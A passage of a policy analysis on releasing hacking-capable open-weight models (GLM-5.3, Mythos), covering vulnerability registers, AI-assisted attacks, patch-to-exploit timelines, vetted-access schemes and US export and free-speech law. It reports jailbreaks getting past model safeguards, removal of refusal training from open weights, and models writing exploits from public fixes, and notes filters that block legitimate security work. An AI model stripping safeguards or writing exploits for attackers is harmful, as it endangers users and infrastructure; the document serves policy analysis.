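Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 as useful to defenders, writing that an open world "must also have an open shield". According to Axios, it also acknowledged that it could not control how people used or modified the model after release. Its main evidence of the benefit to defenders was the public register of 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects, which it said its GLM models in general, not GLM-5.3 alone, had found. Z.ai rated 1,097 of the flaws critical or high in severity, and some were in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs a large share of the world's servers.

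The register listed 53 findings as disclosed and 2,383 as still under embargo when noze read it on August 18, four days after it opened. The details of an embargoed finding stay private while the software's maintainers work on a fix. These figures don't show how many flaws have been fixed, because a project may have fixed a flaw that is still under embargo, and a disclosed flaw may still be unfixed. It was also too early to expect many fixes.

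Two similar efforts suggest how many such findings get fixed. Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects by November 2, and knew of fixes for 629, or about 12%. The security company Trail of Bits lists 2,036 potential bugs in 70 projects, of which 1,357 were confirmed and 466, or 23% of the total, had fixes merged. If maintainers fixed Z.ai's findings at similar rates, they would fix roughly 300 to 560 and leave about 1,900 or more open. This estimate is rough because the projects differ and fixes keep arriving for months after a report.

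Checking and repairing flaws is evidently now harder than finding them. Claude models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws for Anthropic, but outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376. They judged 94% of those to be real, so the backlog almost certainly contains many thousands of real flaws that nobody has reported. Maintainers have their own backlog of reports. Stanley, who coordinates reports for several large projects, wrote in April in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026) that their processes were "bursting at the seams". Stanley agreed with another participant that people who use AI to find a flaw should at least propose a repair when they report it. More copies of a model that finds flaws will not relieve these maintainers unless people also use the copies to check reports and write repairs.

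Embargoes are another difficulty, because they work only as long as nobody else finds the same flaw. One maintainer on the oss-sec mailing list, where developers discuss the security of open-source software, argued that people should treat any flaw found by a language model as already public, since someone else who asks a similar question will probably get a similar answer. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Lang (2026), an engineer at the software company Red Hat, offered duplicate reports as further evidence for this.

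If they are right, the 2,383 embargoed findings became much more dangerous around August 28, when Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights and anyone could run a similar search. Stanley's projects allow up to 90 days for a repair, but Z.ai had held back the weights for two weeks.

The register therefore supports the case for open release less than Z.ai suggested. More than half of the findings came from one company, Clouditera Security, and another 325 came from a laboratory at Tsinghua University. All date from before the public could download GLM-5.3. They show what specialists can do with GLM models, some of which were already open, but not what publishing the newest one added. Z.ai also offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers, a useful service it could run on its own servers without releasing any weights.

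### Evidence of real misuse

On October 6, Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects AI, argued that there was little sign of the damage one might expect if GLM-5.3 were as dangerous as its critics feared. As Blanco (2026) summarises it in *GLM-5.3: ¿tan peligroso como advirtió Anthropic?*, more than a month after the weights were released, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. Lambert went further and claimed that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos itself had leaked in April. He thought there would have been more attacks, but as an acceleration of existing trends rather than a sudden jump.

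The usual reply is that attacks are slow to attribute and private use of a model can't be seen. The Hugging Face breach is good evidence for this. The company had the intruder's full log and a capable model to analyse it, but still could not tell whether the agents ran on a closed or open model. OpenAI, whose security team had noticed the activity on its own systems, provided the answer. If the intruder had used a downloaded copy of a model, no AI company would have had records to check.

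Still, a lack of evidence can't be excused this way forever. People would notice if hospitals and power companies were going offline in large numbers, whichever model was responsible. Lambert was right to treat the warnings as a prediction that could fail, but 39 days was a short test, and harms short of catastrophe matter too.

The claim about April is harder to defend. GLM-5.3 arrived after defenders had been using Mythos Preview for almost five months, and their work may partly explain why September was quiet. A leak in April would have given attackers the same ability before defenders had that head start. The head start was probably modest, though, since few of the flaws in Anthropic's register have known fixes.

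By October, attackers had already used open AI tools in some cases, though none of these is clear evidence about downloadable weights. In August, the Israeli security company Dream reported an attack on Taiwan's government. CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan* attributes it to suspected Chinese hackers using open-source models and calls it the first publicly known autonomous AI hack of a government target. According to Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster*, the attack spread to the national nuclear safety agency and seven energy companies. On August 13, Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed the attack but did not publicly blame any state.

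Tenable adds that the attackers built their system from two open-source agent programs. Such programs only organise the work and can send requests to either an open or a closed model, so their use does not by itself show that the attackers needed downloadable weights. The attack also happened before Z.ai published GLM-5.3, so it isn't evidence for or against that release.

In October, details of two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, leaked before the repair was ready. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell* (2026) reports that the developers had to schedule emergency fixes. Attackers soon used the flaws against a European government body, where investigators saw signs of AI agents, according to The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (2026).

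On October 25, Dream observed another intrusion that used the same flaws. A suspected China-linked group had taken full control of 25 servers in four countries, including three in a network affiliated with the US government. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) reports that the attackers had set up a hacking tool to use models from DeepSeek and Kimi, both of which publish weights. They had also installed Claude Code, Anthropic's coding program. It isn't clear how much each contributed, or whether the attackers ran the Chinese models themselves or paid for a hosted service. If they used a service, its operator could in principle have noticed and banned them.

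None of these reports names GLM-5.3, so Lambert's narrow point still stands. Lambert was less comfortable with the broad one by the end of the month, after a run of serious vulnerabilities that some people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by the earlier post but admitted being nervous and conceded that "fine" may not be the right word for an expensive, forced change in how the industry handles software. That position seems reasonable, because the record so far counts against predictions of immediate disaster but is much too thin to show that publishing such models is safe.

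### Time to patch against time to exploit

A security fix protects only those who install it, and it can help attackers target everyone else. An attacker can compare the old code with the new, work out what was wrong, and write an exploit that works on systems that haven't been updated. This used to take scarce expertise. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* reports that Mythos Preview built working exploits from 8 of 18 recent Firefox security fixes. It also built 8 full exploits from 21 Windows fixes without access to the source code, so keeping code secret is not a complete defence.

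An open-weight model can now do similar work, as GLM-5.3's $1,000 attacks on Firefox showed. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) calls the time between a fix's publication and its arrival on users' computers the patch gap. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, describes its published fixes as routine improvements to avoid drawing attention to them. According to *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (Cornelißen, 2026), the researchers gave GLM-5.3 some simple tools and whatever was public by the day of each release. They told it to look for fixes that had not yet reached users, and it did the rest alone.

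It succeeded against every version that was current between September 17 and October 26. Each time, it produced a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer without a click. Linux.org.ru's *GLM 5.3 превращает исправления в уязвимости* (2026) reports that each exploit took 12 to 48 hours. A similar attempt on Chrome failed after the researchers spent about $100,000, so the danger depends heavily on the software under attack.

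Lambert points out that an attacker with a working exploit still has to get people to visit the page containing it. Anthropic likewise lists finding targets, delivering the exploit and avoiding detection as further work. These steps limit the harm, but Anthropic considers exploit writing to have been the step that depended most on rare skills. A gang that already knows how to lure victims gains a lot from a model that writes the exploits it couldn't write itself.

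For a single flaw, the effect comes down to simple arithmetic:

Days exposed = days from the public fix to its installation − days needed to build an exploit

A user who installs a fix before anyone has built an exploit from it is never exposed to that exploit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fix appears in public code on day 0 and ships on day 7. A home user's browser updates itself on day 7. A hospital installs the update on day 37 because it has to test it with its other systems first.

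| User | Fix installed | Exposure if an exploit takes 28 days | Exposure if it takes 2 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home user | Day 7 | None | 5 days |
| Hospital | Day 37 | 9 days | 35 days |

The faster exploit puts the home user at risk for the first time and nearly quadruples the hospital's exposure. To keep its exposure from rising, the hospital would have to install fixes within 11 days instead of 37. A model can help by testing updates, but it can't make the hospital buy new equipment or schedule downtime.

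The formula leaves out the main benefit of giving defenders a good model, which is that they find flaws that would otherwise have stayed open until an attacker found them. In the Firefox experiment, for example, each attack relied on a flaw that nobody had made public. The researchers reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159 on October 27. Perhaps 200 million users are safer as a result. If defenders keep removing flaws faster than programmers add new ones, attackers will eventually have fewer to find, and the balance could shift towards defence.

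But reaching that point means publishing thousands of fixes, and attackers can study each one while users who are slow to update remain exposed. The risk of releasing a model like GLM-5.3 is therefore concentrated in the first months, before people have repaired the flaws it can find, and among organisations that install updates late. Software makers can reduce this risk by shipping each fix sooner after its code becomes public, and by not publishing fixes at the same time for flaws that an attacker could combine. The model's developer can reduce it only before releasing the weights.

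## Choosing between a delay, vetted access and full release

A developer worried about a model's hacking ability has options between publishing the weights immediately and withholding them. For example, it can run the model on its own servers for selected users, or publish the weights after giving defenders some time with the model. The choices differ most in how much the developer can undo if it turns out to be wrong.

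| Option | Who can use the model | What the developer can still reverse | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| No release | Its own staff | Everything, unless someone steals the weights | Defenders gain nothing while rivals catch up |
| Finished results only | Customers of a security product, who never prompt the model | The whole service | A report of a flaw also helps an attacker |
| Vetted access | Approved people and organisations | Any user's access | Good defenders wait outside, or a thief takes over an approved account |
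| Hosted service with safeguards | Anyone with an account | Access and safeguards, for everyone at once | Jailbreaks get through, and filters block honest work |
| Smaller or older open model | Everyone | Nothing, though the best model stays closed | Others retrain it |
| Delayed weights | Partners first, then everyone | Everything until publication, nothing afterwards | The delay ends before people have repaired their software |
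| Immediate weights | Everyone | Nothing | Attackers and defenders start on the same day |

A gated repository belongs near the bottom of the table, although it resembles vetted access. Any approved user can pass the files on, as somebody did with LLaMA.

A developer that starts with a delay or vetted access can widen access month by month and eventually publish the weights, but it can't return to vetted access after publishing them. This favours a cautious start when the evidence is poor, though it hurts the defenders who have to wait for access.

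### Anthropic and Mythos

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, it said it did not plan to make the model generally available. *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One of them, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Anthropic expected such abilities to spread soon and wanted defenders to repair the most important software first.

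Anthropic gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It also committed up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. Participants used the model through Anthropic's service or a large cloud platform, so Anthropic could revoke any participant's access.

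In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing, from more than 15 countries and in industries such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimated that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people. Rationing access this way is sensible, since one repair in widely used code protects everybody who runs it. But only about 200 organisations had the most advanced tools, and Anthropic thought hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need them. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access.

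Anthropic then released one model in two versions. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, which had extra safeguards, but only vetted users could use Mythos 5. A week earlier, Anthropic had written that no developer it knew of had safeguards robust enough for a general release, and that making them both strong and precise was a major challenge. Fable 5's safeguards gave up some precision by blocking "dual-use" security work, which can serve either attack or defence. An Anthropic manager told Axios that this would also block some legitimate work. A US government order soon interrupted access to both versions.

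By August there was another option. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes Claude Security, a product in which Mythos 5 scans a customer's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested repairs. The customer can't ask the model for an exploit. This must lower the risk a great deal, but a malicious customer could still give the list to another model and ask it for an exploit. Anthropic says the scans are for code the customer owns, but ownership may be hard to check because private projects contain so much copied open-source code.

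Since October 6, security professionals have been able to apply to use the Mythos models through a programme with three levels of access (Anthropic, *Cyber Verification Program*, 2026).

| Level | Examples of permitted work | Who may apply | User limit | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to break-ins, analysing malicious software, checking reported flaws | Individuals and organisations | None by default | Two days |
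| Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised test attacks on systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None; Anthropic reviews each case with the US government |

Individuals must show government ID and may have to take a live selfie. A company that wants Red Team Access must provide evidence of its security work, such as professional certifications or a redacted test report, and confirm that it runs background checks. The original Glasswing members move to Specialized Access. Some activities, such as extortion and the mass destruction of data, remain forbidden at every level, and Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access if it sees a violation.

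The newest model in the programme is Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, about a third of Mythos Preview's prices. By default, Anthropic keeps users' data for 30 days to look for misuse. Because the model is also very capable in biology, life scientists have to apply through a separate verification programme.

The new rules partly address the complaint that vetted lists leave out most defenders. An independent researcher who had little chance of joining Glasswing in April can now apply with a passport and expect an answer in about two days. That would still be too slow for a company in the middle of a break-in, so defenders need to apply before an emergency. Attackers also have a reason to steal approved accounts, which is presumably why Anthropic requires organisations to replace their access keys at least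 every seven days, though it largely relies on them to attest that they do.

### Z.ai and GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14 and said it would publish the weights in about two weeks, after more safety work. Gabriel Wagner of the consultancy Concordia AI told Baptista and Chen that he knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese lab had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying weights.

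Selected security partners got access first, in what Axios called controlled environments. But *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, which appeared while the weights were still pending, also listed the model as available through Z.ai's paid service and coding plans starting at $18 a month. If ordinary customers could already use it there, the delay mostly kept them from downloading the weights. The delay would still have had some value, because Z.ai could watch and block what customers did on its service.

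The weights came out on August 28, 14 days after the announcement. Cornelißen gives that date, and ifeng's Chinese-language report of August 29 says Z.ai had announced the release the previous evening. noze, which read the page on September 2, dates the release to August 25. noze may have used the date Z.ai created the page or uploaded the files.

GLM-5.3 has 753 billion weights, a little over a quarter as many as Kimi K3. GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller model that Z.ai published on August 27, has about 320 billion. Flash has the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. GLM-5.3 has its own licence, which noze found to be nearly identical except for one clause. Under that clause, a company that sells access to the model must pass a Z.ai security review before any commercial use if it and its affiliates have taken in more than $10 billion over twelve months. Z.ai decides what the review covers. Everyone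 else may run, alter, fine-tune and sell the model.

There is little public evidence that the two weeks of testing changed anything. Z.ai wrote in the model card that the model's cyber capability "developed faster than we expected", but didn't describe the safety assessment or its results. The hacking scores in the card are the ones Z.ai had published on August 14. The American and Japanese institutes later got broadly similar results from GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench, so the safety work evidently did not remove much of its ability to write exploits. The work didn't make the safeguards robust either, since Fasano and colleagues got past them in most attempts. Z.ai may have fixed other problems without saying so, and Cornelißen thinks outsiders can't judge what the delay achieved.

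Z.ai had also promised to limit the most sensitive cyber functions to verified users. It could enforce this on its own service, for which it had described systems that screen requests and monitor the model's work. The downloadable version's only protection is its training to refuse malicious tasks, and users can remove that. Neither the model card nor the licence, as noze describes it, withholds any part of the model from people who download it. In practice, the restriction ended on August 28 for anyone with the hardware to run the model.

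Compressed versions of Z.ai's model appeared on the day of its release, and Cornelißen calculated that a 467-gigabyte one would just fit on a Mac Studio costing a little over €10,000. By September 2, five days after the release, noze counted 94,403 downloads of the original and 74,544 of Unsloth's compressed versions. Downloads are not the same as users, but Z.ai already had no realistic way to reverse its decision to release the model.

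### OpenAI's verified users and Meta's older models

OpenAI also kept its most permissive cyber models closed, but planned from the start to give many more people access than Anthropic did. A week after Anthropic announced Glasswing, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber and said it would expand its Trusted Access for Cyber programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who uses them.

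OpenAI says its classifiers refuse fewer requests from approved defenders but still restrict requests that could cause real harm. In May it offered GPT-5.5-Cyber, which has still fewer restrictions, to a smaller group responsible for critical infrastructure. Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) cites a person familiar with the model who said it was roughly on par with Mythos. GPT-5.6-Cyber followed in August, days after OpenAI delayed Astra, a stronger model, because of that model's hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that OpenAI was also expanding Daybreak, its wider programme for defenders, and dividing it into two tiers.

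An impostor is more likely to get onto a list of thousands than a list of 50, but the longer list also reaches far more of the people who maintain ordinary software. Anthropic's October rules, with identity checks for individuals and stricter ones for riskier work, look much closer to OpenAI's approach than to the original Glasswing. Both companies seem to have concluded that a small list was useful for a few months at most.

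Meta combines open and closed releases. In August it published Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-weight model, and promised the weights of the much larger Muse Spark 1.2 "in the next few weeks", according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). Meta released those weights on October 15 as Muse Spark Open. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) gives the model's size as 816 billion weights.

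Meta released a stronger model, Muse Wonder, three days before Muse Spark Open. AiSeek's *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open* (2026) counts Muse Spark Open as only the second open-weight model in the Muse series, after Glimmer, so Meta evidently kept Wonder's weights private. Waiting to publish a model's weights until a stronger model is out gives the developer time to see how people misuse the older one as a service. The delay doesn't guarantee a low marginal risk, because that depends on what other developers' open models can do, not on whether Meta has a stronger model.

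*Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions* (Chen, 2026) reports that Meta said the model had received extra safety training and met the thresholds of its risk framework. Others may soon undo the extra training. On the day of the release, PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) announced software support for fine-tuning the model and for reinforcement learning, the method OpenAI's researchers had used to make gpt-oss more dangerous. Honest developers need these tools to adapt the model, but their availability makes Meta's test of what outsiders could do with the weights far more important than how the original model behaves.

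### How much time a delay gives defenders

A delay lets defenders find flaws with the new model and repair them before attackers have it. The repair has to reach users as well, so the time available for finding a flaw is roughly

Days to find it = length of the head start − days to write a patch − days for users to install it

According to the May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took an average of two weeks to patch. The software industry usually waits about 45 days after a patch before disclosing a flaw's details, so that users have time to update. If the maintainer hasn't produced a patch, the industry usually waits no more than 90 days from discovery. The slow case below assumes that a patch takes all 90 days and users then need another 45.

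| Head start | Length | Days to find a flaw, average patch (14 + 45) | Days to find a flaw, slow patch (90 + 45) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3, announcement to weights | 14 days | −45 | −121 |
| Muse Spark 1.2, August 10 to October 15 | 66 days | 7 | −69 |
| Mythos Preview's announcement to GLM-5.3's weights | 143 days | 84 | 8 |

A negative number means time has run out before anyone starts looking for flaws. If one of Z.ai's partners had reported a flaw on August 14, an average maintainer would have finished the patch on August 28, the day GLM-5.3 became available for anyone to download. Users would then have needed another 45 days to install it. Defenders with Mythos Preview could report a flaw as late as June 30 and still expect most users to have the patch by August 28.

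These figures are probably optimistic. The 45 days are a convention, and many hospitals and factories take longer. The two-week average presumably covers only flaws that somebody had patched. By May 22, open-source maintainers had fixed 75 (14%) of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them, although many of the reports were recent. However, some Glasswing partners had been using Mythos Preview for several weeks before April 7, so their head start was longer than 143 days.

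A two-week delay can help a company that repairs its own code and runs it on its own servers. Anthropic says that customers of Claude Security used an ordinary Claude model to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. They were faster than open-source projects largely because they didn't have to wait for volunteers. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. A short delay benefits large software companies much more than the many organisations that wait for someone else's update.

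If the developer keeps the weights on its own computers and no defender can use the model, the delay postpones attacks, which has some value, but the flaws that only this model can find are still there when the delay ends. To get those flaws fixed before release, the developer has to give people who can repair widely used software access to the model and enough time to make the repairs.

In May, some maintainers were already asking Anthropic to slow down its vulnerability reports because they couldn't write patches fast enough. In August, Anthropic set up a $35 million fund for open-source security, but the fund provides Claude credits, which help only where a model can do the checking and patching. Three security organisations concluded in a joint report, quoted by CyberScoop, that defenders were "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term.

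A developer also cannot decide how long its head start lasts. In June, Anthropic forecast that many other companies would have models like Mythos within six to twelve months. Eighty-seven days later, Z.ai published GLM-5.3, which roughly matched Mythos Preview in a later comparison by Anthropic. AISI's estimated lag of four to seven months is a better guide to how long restricting a leading closed model is likely to protect anyone. A developer that leads only among open models has even less time, since a rival may publish a similar model the next month.

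A developer could delay publishing a model until maintainers have fixed a stated share of the serious software flaws that the model found, with a latest date so that slow projects can't block the release forever. A fixed date is easier to announce, but it has little to do with whether people are ready. The share of flaws fixed would also show outsiders what the delay had achieved. This approach doesn't work for biology, where defences take much longer to prepare.

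### What each choice costs the developer

Withholding Mythos Preview was easier for Anthropic than withholding GLM-5.3 would have been for Z.ai. Anthropic sells access to closed models, so it can charge vetted users for Mythos and everybody else for Fable. It gave up nothing by keeping the weights private, because it had never planned to release them. The restriction also let Anthropic decide who could use a tool that security companies badly wanted. None of this shows that safety was a pretext, and the flaws that Anthropic's partners found were real.

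Z.ai attracts developers largely by giving them models as good as the expensive closed ones. KrASIA reports that Z.ai's shares had risen more than 2,000% between its stock market listing in January and late June, as GLM-5.2 drew attention for coming close to the leading American models. The shares fell 3.6% on the day Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and the delay, though it is hard to tell from one day's trading why investors sold. Z.ai could delay releasing the weights for two weeks without changing its business, but keeping them private permanently would have meant competing with Anthropic and OpenAI as another closed service, with a model that was worse at writing exploits.

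The licence's security review also looks partly commercial. A very large cloud company could offer GLM-5.3 to many customers, so there is some reason to check the company's safeguards. But a criminal can rent the model from a small host, which needs no review, or run it themselves. The clause affects the few companies large enough to take much of Z.ai's hosting business, and it lets Z.ai set the terms on which they compete.

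Ars Technica presented Meta's August promise to release the weights as another attempt to revive a struggling AI strategy and to set the company apart from OpenAI and Anthropic. After that promise, cancelling the release because of a bad test result would have been embarrassing and expensive. A developer that wants to be able to stop a release over safety test results would do better to finish the tests before promising the weights.

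## What the law allows

Few laws prevent developers from publishing dangerous models. As of December 2026, the United States, the European Union and China have no general ban on publishing the weights of models that are good at hacking. The EU comes closest by requiring developers of the largest models to assess and reduce serious risks. Most other rules apply to companies that run a model as a service, or to people who commit crimes with one.

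| Place | Can a developer publish the weights? | Who has legal duties | A model from abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, federal law | Yes; the government's pre-release review is voluntary and covers closed models | Mainly users, under criminal law | Americans may generally download and run it, though officials have threatened sanctions on Chinese developers |
| California, and New York from January 2027 | Yes, if the developer publishes the required safety documents | Developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing | The same duties, which a state would struggle to enforce overseas |
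| European Union | Yes, but the developer of a model with "systemic risk" must reduce that risk | Developers; hubs must deal with notices of illegal content | The same duties once the model is on the EU market |
| China | Yes, though Beijing was reportedly considering export limits | Companies that offer AI services to the public in China | Regulators can block a foreign service that breaks the rules |

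### The American review of new models

President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, set up a review for models with advanced hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners.

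All of this is voluntary. Section 3(c) rules out reading the review as authority to require licences for the "publication, release, or distribution of new AI models". Section 4 directs the attorney general to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers, which was already a federal crime.

The order has no exception for open weights, but officials added one in August when they wrote the framework for carrying out the review. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that the framework defines a covered model as a closed-source one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The framework also includes a statement that nothing in it restricts open models after their release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). The White House had still not published the framework in September, according to CBS News' *White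 House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

The exemption may not last. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* that officials had told AI companies they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models. Xinhua, China's state news agency, also reported in *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) that open-weight models could face review later if their abilities advance far enough. Fortune (2026) reported that companies working with open weights didn't know whether they could submit a model voluntarily.

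This exemption is hard to defend on safety grounds, since nobody can undo an open release if a danger is discovered later. Tech Policy Press opposes a ban on open models but argues for reviewing them, since their ordinary use also poses foreseeable risks. The best argument for the exemption is probably that smaller developers can't afford a long review, but officials could have addressed that by making the review short.

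Including open models in the framework would have less effect on Chinese ones. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen", since it depends on companies wanting to stay on good terms with the US government. The government can still test a Chinese model without the developer's cooperation if the model is already available as a service, as Kimi K3 was before Moonshot published its weights.

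Section 3(c) also protects publishers only by limiting how officials may read one section of the order. It doesn't stop Congress from passing a licensing law or an agency from using powers it already has. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export law to restrict two of Anthropic's models.

### The export directive against Mythos 5 and Fable 5

Anthropic received the department's letter on June 12. It required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees, could use Mythos 5 or Fable 5, inside or outside the United States. The company couldn't sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

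Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the government had apparently learned of a way to jailbreak Fable 5. Anthropic had reviewed a demonstration that essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The model found minor flaws that were already known, and Anthropic said other public models could find them without a jailbreak. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in statute.

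Commerce had sent an "is informed" letter, the export lawyers' term for a letter telling a single company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The law firm Mayer Brown describes the letter's two legal grounds in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other was a rule about exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The firm thought the models' reported hacking abilities gave the second ground some factual basis, but it knew of no precedent for using that rule against every foreigner in the world.

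Commerce also had to show that letting someone use a model counts as exporting it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this is a considerable stretch. A user sends a prompt and receives an answer, but never sees the weights or source code. Commerce had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export if the underlying technology wasn't transferred. A bill then before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's supporters thought the department didn't already have it.

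The department's best reply might be that access may transfer the technology if a rival can copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means training its own model on many of the other model's answers. The Harvard essay answers by comparing this to ordinary software. An engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code, the machine-readable version of a program, but the export rules don't treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

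On June 23, a customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive. Three days later, Commerce allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the list had more than 100 organisations, all US companies or federal agencies. A letter dated June 30 ended the licence requirement for both models after 18 days. Its wording, quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), covers exports, re-exports and transfers within a country.

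The dispute ended in a deal in which Anthropic said it would give federal authorities its frontier models to test before release, and would work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks. With the directive gone, a court had little reason to decide quickly whether Commerce had been right about the law. Another developer could therefore receive a similar letter and face the same uncertainty.

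The directive took effect within hours because Anthropic ran the models on servers it controlled. On June 13, Z.ai published GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, a release Lawfare describes as the market's reply. Neither the US government nor Z.ai could have withdrawn that model 18 days later.

### How export law treats published weights

The Export Administration Regulations, which govern what people may send out of the United States, restrict public files less than private ones. Under section 734.7, unclassified technology or software is not subject to the regulations once someone has "published" it by making it available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. Posting it on a public website is enough. The exception exists partly to protect the free exchange of information.

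This produces an odd result for AI. Suppose Commerce requires a licence to send a certain model's weights to China. An American developer would break the law by emailing them to a laboratory in Beijing without a licence. If the developer instead posted them publicly on Hugging Face, the laboratory could still download them, but the developer could argue that the regulations no longer apply.

If Commerce sent an "is informed" letter while the weights were private, it could still argue that the licence requirement already covered the upload. The developer would reply that the upload itself made the weights public and so exempt. Anthropic's case does not help answer this question because Anthropic never meant to publish its models. The exemption is also less certain for a gated repository than for an open one, because the weights may not count as published if the uploader approves each user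 or forbids them to share the files.

The US government has tried once to control model weights directly, through a Biden administration rule issued in January 2025. The rule covered closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ computational operations but excluded open-weight models, according to the law firm King & Spalding. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight one. Each stronger open release could therefore have freed more closed models from control, much as each release can raise the baseline for judging marginal risk. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it.

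Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control once they publish weights. He thinks export controls can still work, "but only at the right chokepoints". These chokepoints have to be things a government can still withhold after the files are public.

The law can restrict access to computing power, and the Commerce Department tightened its rules on this in November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the new rule requires a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that provide "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China. Chinese developers can rent chips abroad that they cannot import, so the rule could slow the training of a future Kimi or GLM model and raise the cost of running it for millions of customers. The rule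 does not affect people in the United States who have already downloaded a model such as GLM-5.3 and run it on their own workstations.

Applying export controls to open models themselves would be much more disruptive. Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* argues that they would force distributors to check users' identities, which would end open access. That seems right, since a hub can't keep a file from people in certain countries while letting anonymous visitors download it.

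### The free-speech objection

The First Amendment to the US Constitution is another obstacle to restricting publication. American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which are rules that make people get the government's permission before they speak. If publishing weights is a form of speech, a law requiring a licence to publish them would look like a prior restraint.

The fight over encryption in the 1990s provides a precedent. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program, but export rules required a licence. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals court held that the code was protected speech and that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint. The court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before it ruled again. In *Junger v. Daley*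 (2000), another appeals court also found that source code was protected, because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

This reasoning applies less well to weights. A programmer can read Bernstein's code to learn how the encryption works, but nobody reads the 753 billion weights of Z.ai's model to learn the company's views. Mark and Scher (2025) conclude that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model, but not its weights. They still regard a restriction on open release as an administrative prior restraint.

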